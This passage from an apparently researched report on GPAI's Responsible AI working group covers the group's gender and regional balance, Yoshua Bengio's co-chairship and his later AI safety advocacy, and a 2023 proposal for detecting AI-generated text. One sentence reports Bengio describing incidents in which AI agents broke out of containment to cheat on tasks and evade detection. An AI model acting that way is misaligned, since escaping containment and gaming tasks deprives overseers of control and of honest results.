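Clark and Kohli both belonged to the 2020 intake, most of which left at the same time. There is no sign that the companies pulled out in protest or that GPAI pushed them out. OpenAI kept a connection to GPAI through Sarah Shoker, who was in the data governance group in 2023. Anthropic and DeepMind had nobody in any of the four groups that year. Both may have come to prefer dealing with governments directly, but the lists don't show whether they did.

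### Women in the group

GPAI reported in 2020 that women made up 40% of the group, and repeated the sentence word for word in 2022. The figure was correct in 2020, when 12 of the 30 experts were women, but almost certainly wrong in 2022. The group then had 64 members, so 25 women would have been 39% and 26 would have been 41%.

Judging by their names, about 21 of the members in 2022 were women, or 33%. Twelve had stayed on from 2021. Five came from the pandemic subgroup, which had always had few women (six of 21 members in 2020), and four were among the other 11 newcomers. For the total to reach 25, eight of those 11 would have had to be women.

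The official figure for 2023 was 31%. Going by names again, about 12 of the 44 experts were women, or 27%. If both observers were women, the total would be 14 out of 45, or 31%. On the last roster, women were back to about 35% of the experts. A count from names can be off by one or two, but it is fairly clear that the proportion of women fell in both 2022 and 2023, starting while GPAI was still reporting 40%. Both reports said the group would work to increase the number of women.

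The group was not unusual in this. Across all 150 of GPAI's experts, GPAI put the share of women at 33% in 2023.

### Latin America, Africa and South Asia

In 2020 and again in 2022, GPAI wrote that the group needed more people from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. As a rough measure, experts from Latin America, Africa and South Asia made up five out of 30 (17%) in 2020, ten out of 64 (16%) in 2022 and seven out of 44 (16%) in 2023. The 2020 and 2022 counts use the countries where GPAI said people were based, and the 2023 count uses the country printed beside each name. Counting the 2022 list by printed country would give 12 people, or 19%, so the share hardly changed by either method.

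The range of countries did widen a little. In 2020 the five experts were from Argentina, India and Mexico. By 2023 the seven were from Brazil, Colombia, India, Mexico and Senegal. The Senegalese expert, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, was the first in the group from an African country, three years after it began. Rachel Adams of Research ICT Africa joined him on the last roster. The data governance group already had experts from Ghana and South Africa in 2022, although its share from the three regions was about the same, at eight out of 43.

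New countries joining GPAI explain some of this. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye became Members on 22 November 2022, according to the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2022), and the 2023 list has one expert from Senegal, two from Serbia and one from Türkiye. But membership did not guarantee a place in this group. Carolina Aguerre, whom GPAI had listed under Argentina since 2021, was no longer in the group by 2023, just after Argentina joined. Germany and Singapore, both founding Members, had no one in the group that year either.

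Experts could also come from countries that were not GPAI members. Juan David Gutierrez of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, for example, was on the 2023 list. Self-nomination made this easier, and using it more often might have improved the group's balance more than waiting for new governments to join.

People from these regions had more influence in the projects than you would expect from their numbers. Two of the eight project co-leads on the last roster, Gutierrez and Ricaurte, worked in Latin America. In 2022 the only co-lead with a link to the three regions was Margarita Sordo-Sanchez, whom GPAI listed under Mexico but who worked at a hospital in Boston.

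### Criticism from inside GPAI

In 2020, GPAI's own pandemic subgroup wrote that it wanted more women and more members from the Global South. That year, in a study for the working group, The Future Society criticised responsible AI projects in general for not consulting a wide enough range of people, and warned that this could damage their credibility. The working group endorsed this criticism, which could also have been applied to its own list of experts.

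Joanna Shields chaired GPAI's full body of experts until late 2022. As she left, she told governments in GPAI's 2022 report, "We need to be inclusive and create further collaborations ..." A year later, under her successor Inma Martinez, GPAI again called for more countries to take part, especially poorer ones.

GPAI responded mostly by admitting new Members and consulting more widely. In 2020 the working group planned to gather views from marginalised groups through the OECD, the World Health Organization and UNESCO. That might have improved the group's reports, but the people consulted would not choose its projects or sign its recommendations. The experts could do little more about the membership because governments made the appointments.

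## Yoshua Bengio's role and the later advocacy on AI safety

Most of the evidence suggests that Yoshua Bengio's work co-chairing the GPAI working group did not lead to his warnings about advanced AI, for which he is now much better known. He co-chaired the group before he came to see AI as a danger to humanity within his own lifetime, and under him the group worked on climate change, social media and medicine.

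After Régis took over as co-chair in January 2022, Bengio led the drug discovery project with Alice Oh. GPAI still listed him as an expert that November, but without a title, and he is not on the 2023 list.

### The group's work under Bengio

The group formed five committees in 2020. Those on climate and social media produced its two main projects for 2021, and work on drug discovery continued jointly with the pandemic subgroup. The group did not choose education or governance as a project that year. In hindsight, the governance committee is the most interesting, because GPAI had suggested that it could work on certifying, assessing and auditing AI systems, and government AI safety institutes took up much the same work a few years later.

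Two outside organisations, Climate Change AI and the Centre for AI and Climate, worked with the group on the climate project's recommendations to governments, of which there were 50 by Mila's count. The recommendations covered helpful uses of AI, such as forecasting solar power output, and ways AI raises emissions, such as through the energy computing uses.

The social media project looked at recommender algorithms, which choose what each user sees. These algorithms learn from a user's behaviour, but that behaviour depends partly on what the algorithm has already shown. In theory, this loop can push people towards extreme or harmful material. Studies by outsiders had found effects ranging from large to none. GPAI's experts thought the results conflicted because of the studies' methods, since nobody outside a company could run a proper experiment. They proposed that governments and companies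 run experiments together, giving different groups of users different versions of the algorithm and comparing the results. New Zealand's government invited one company to try this.

This was arguably the closest the group came under Bengio to the central worry of AI safety research, that a system optimizing for its assigned target, in this case keeping users engaged, will have effects nobody wanted. But the experts treated it as a question about regulating platforms.

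The drug discovery project aimed to make it easier to do open research with AI on new medicines, or on new uses for old ones. Régis told Mila that the group was interested in diseases affecting economically vulnerable regions. Allison Cohen and Elliot Layne at Mila supported the research. The project published a "further call to action" in October 2022.

The dangers discussed in this work are disinformation, extremism, harassment and carbon emissions. GPAI's archive lists 12 publications by the group for 2020 to 2022. Judging by their titles, none is about losing control of AI or about highly capable systems in general.

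### Bengio's public record from 2023

On 29 March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

*Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, in which Bengio explained why he signed, is more cautious than his later statements. He thought the likely danger was people misusing AI, and wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, because harm to people alive today is more tangible. He repeated his long-standing view that governments should pay for AI in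 neglected areas such as health and climate, both of which his GPAI group had worked on.

Bengio went further two months later, in May 2023, when he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were the lead signatories of a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed, as Obsolete recounts.

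That August, Bengio described in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how he had changed his mind. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that AI more capable than people could escape their control. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then seemed better at reasoning without any obvious change in its basic design. Bengio had spent over two years on his own method for improving reasoning in neural networks, so he could imagine the remaining gap closing. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

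Since then he has spent much of his time on expert assessments for governments. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its AI safety summit in November 2023. In November 2024 he previewed it for GPAI's plenary and sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, according to Emerj.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit. His launch post describes its aim as AI that is safe by design and can guard against the dangers of AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. His approach, set out in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, is to build "Scientist AIs" without agency, which would advance human knowledge and monitor AI agents. That December, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) named three kinds of catastrophe: chaos caused by weak actors,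 power concentrated among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI.

By 2026, Bengio was talking mainly about AI agents. On a panel that February, he named their growing autonomy as the most significant change of the year, because agents can work for days with passwords and internet access while people supervise them less. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

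On 1 July, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa published its first report on AI. According to Mila, one of the report's main findings was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on 11 September, Bengio discussed recent incidents in which agents had broken out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

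Five days later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. BNN Bloomberg ran the interview as *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He had also made the nuclear comparison in 2023. The most recent interview is CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from 24 November.

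### Whether the GPAI post led to the warnings

Bengio's time as co-chair does not seem to have led to his later advocacy on AI safety. The open letter came 14 months after his last weeks in the post, and ChatGPT was released in between. What he wrote when he signed is stronger evidence: "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago." A year earlier was March 2022, about two months after he had stepped down. If his time as co-chair had made him fear advanced AI, he should have been more willing to sign by then.

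Bengio also probably learned little about the danger of AI at GPAI. He already knew Russell's argument in 2019, before GPAI existed. Russell was an observer in the working group by 2021, so the two may well have discussed it there, but Bengio says the argument did not change his outlook until 2023. The group's agenda is also weak evidence that GPAI influenced his views, because he had been working on drug discovery, climate and bias before GPAI and probably brought those interests to the group.

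Bengio's account mentions GPAI only once, in a list of work that grew out of his conversations with social scientists about ethical and legal guardrails: the Montréal Declaration, his leadership of the GPAI group, and a project with UNESCO on gaps in AI governance. He attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own research, though people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* gives the same chronology, with a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and a slow adjustment over the winter and spring, but it is based on an interview with him and so does not independently confirm his account. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* is also consistent with that account, as it gives discrimination and the concentration of power as examples of the harms he had discussed in the past.

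Bengio has said little in public about GPAI. In 2021 he and Chatila wrote that a partnership of the "whole of society" was among the things that most excited them about joining. He is not known to have assessed how well GPAI worked, though few people are better placed to compare it with what followed.

The best argument for connecting Bengio's GPAI role to his later safety work is that it gave him practice. Canada and France wanted to model GPAI on the IPCC, the UN panel that summarises climate science for governments, and Science|Business called Bengio its "star recruit" at the launch in 2020. GPAI did not work like the IPCC, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI*, because two countries organised all the substantive work and the other members felt little ownership. Bengio has led both the Safety Report and the UN panel on AI, which are closer to the IPCC model. His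 time at GPAI may have made him a more obvious choice to lead them, though his Turing Award and famous change of mind would probably have been enough.

Governments could help choose who did the writing at GPAI, but their role in the Safety Report is advisory. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated representatives to a panel that could comment on the report, while Bengio and the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. The UN panel looks more like GPAI in one respect, since its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity.

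The bodies Bengio worked with later are also more cautious about giving advice than GPAI, whose experts made recommendations freely. The Safety Report makes none, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him as saying that this puts "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The UN panel avoided recommendations too, to keep its work from becoming politicised. Bengio's experience at GPAI may have led to this caution, but he has not said so. In February 2026 he suggested a compromise in which scientists would set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing one.

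Some of Bengio's colleagues from the group also worked on the Safety Report. Lee Tiedrich, who co-led the group's environment project in 2022, was a senior adviser on the report. APO's library catalogue entry *Yoshua Bengio* lists Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, an expert in the group by 2023, among the names on the 2026 edition. This overlap is weak evidence of a link between the group and the report, because the report has a great many contributors and the same specialists often serve on several international AI panels.

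Bengio may have learned something at GPAI about running an expert panel for governments, but very little evidence suggests that his work there made him afraid of AI.

### The detection paper of July 2023

Bengio's work with GPAI and his advocacy on AI safety overlap in one publication. In July 2023, four months after the open letter, the social media project published a proposal by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*. Bengio is the last of its 16 authors. GPAI lists eight of them, including Chatila and Russell, as experts of the working group, and the other eight, including Bengio, as invited specialists. He had evidently given up or lost his seat in the group by then.

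Under the proposal, a company would have to demonstrate a tool that reliably recognises the output of a new state-of-the-art model before releasing the model, and then let the public use the tool for free. The company could choose the method. It might hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the text, or it might keep a log of everything the model produces and search that log for matches, as plagiarism checkers do. Knott and colleagues thought the log would be more reliable than a watermark when someone paraphrases the text to disguise it.

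Their precedent was OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019, during which the company studied possible misuse. Automatic classifiers could then spot the model's text with about 95% accuracy in passages of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions adapted to a particular subject. OpenAI did not repeat this process for later models, and the authors wanted to make something like it compulsory.

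Most of their reasons concern everyday harms. Teachers need to know who wrote an essay, platforms need to catch disinformation campaigns, and the police need to deal with more convincing fraud. They do cite the open letter, and present their rule as one part of what it called for, which included watermarking. They also suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for international oversight, but consider arms treaties a more distant comparison because "foundation models don't pose direct risks to life and limb".

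That sentence is odd under Bengio's name two months after the extinction statement. It most likely refers to the models of 2023, about which he had said something similar in March, while the extinction statement was about what might come later. He was also one of 16 authors and may not have objected to it.

A shorter version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), appeared in a journal that October with 12 authors, again including Bengio, Russell and Chatila. Its argument relies less on a general right to know whether a machine wrote something and more on the needs of particular readers, much as with rules on food labels. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues also concede that detectors that examine only the finished text will stop working as models improve. This strengthens their case for making developers responsible, since only developers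 can build detection into the model.

How much the proposal affected the law is hard to tell. GPAI's archive describes the social media project's work in 2023 as influential in developing the European Union's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, but gives no details. The idea was already in circulation. China had required providers to mark generated content in 2022, and the European Parliament had added a transparency clause for generative models in June 2023, a month before the paper. The authors knew this and asked for more precise wording. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected. The paper may have helped to sharpen that wording, but the EU did not adopt its main demand, which was to make a free public detector a condition of release.

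The paper suggests that, in Bengio's case, influence ran from AI safety into the working group. He had already changed his mind and left the post by the time the paper appeared. He and Russell had also both signed the open letter it cites, as the list in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* confirms.

### Other experts and the dispute over extinction risk

Bengio's advocacy on AI safety came after his work with the group, but Russell had published his book on controlling advanced AI before GPAI began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also came from AI safety. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence and had earlier run the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He is on the 2022 member list but not the 2021 one, so he arrived too late to influence the agenda under Bengio. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society worked mainly on the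 group's environment project.

Two of the later co-chairs then moved towards AI safety. Régis became co-director of the research programme at Canada's AI safety institute in December 2024. Rossi co-chairs the OECD's expert group on AI futures, which discusses the long-term risks that the working group had mostly not addressed. An undated OECD profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, lists Bengio in the same group, so at least one of the first two co-chairs joined the OECD's network.

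Russell, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, chaired that group's meeting with Rossi in November 2024, a year and a half after the extinction statement. Some participants were worried about losing control of advanced AI, but most were reluctant to make it a near-term priority, according to Emerj, whose chief executive took part. They agreed more easily on planning for different scenarios, including the effects of AI on banking, education and the life sciences.

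The views of the working group's AI ethics specialists are less clear, because GPAI published joint reports and did not record what individual experts, such as Joanna Bryson and Virginia Dignum, thought about extinction. Neither Bryson nor Dignum co-wrote the detection paper, but neither did most of the group's other experts, so their absence does not indicate disagreement.
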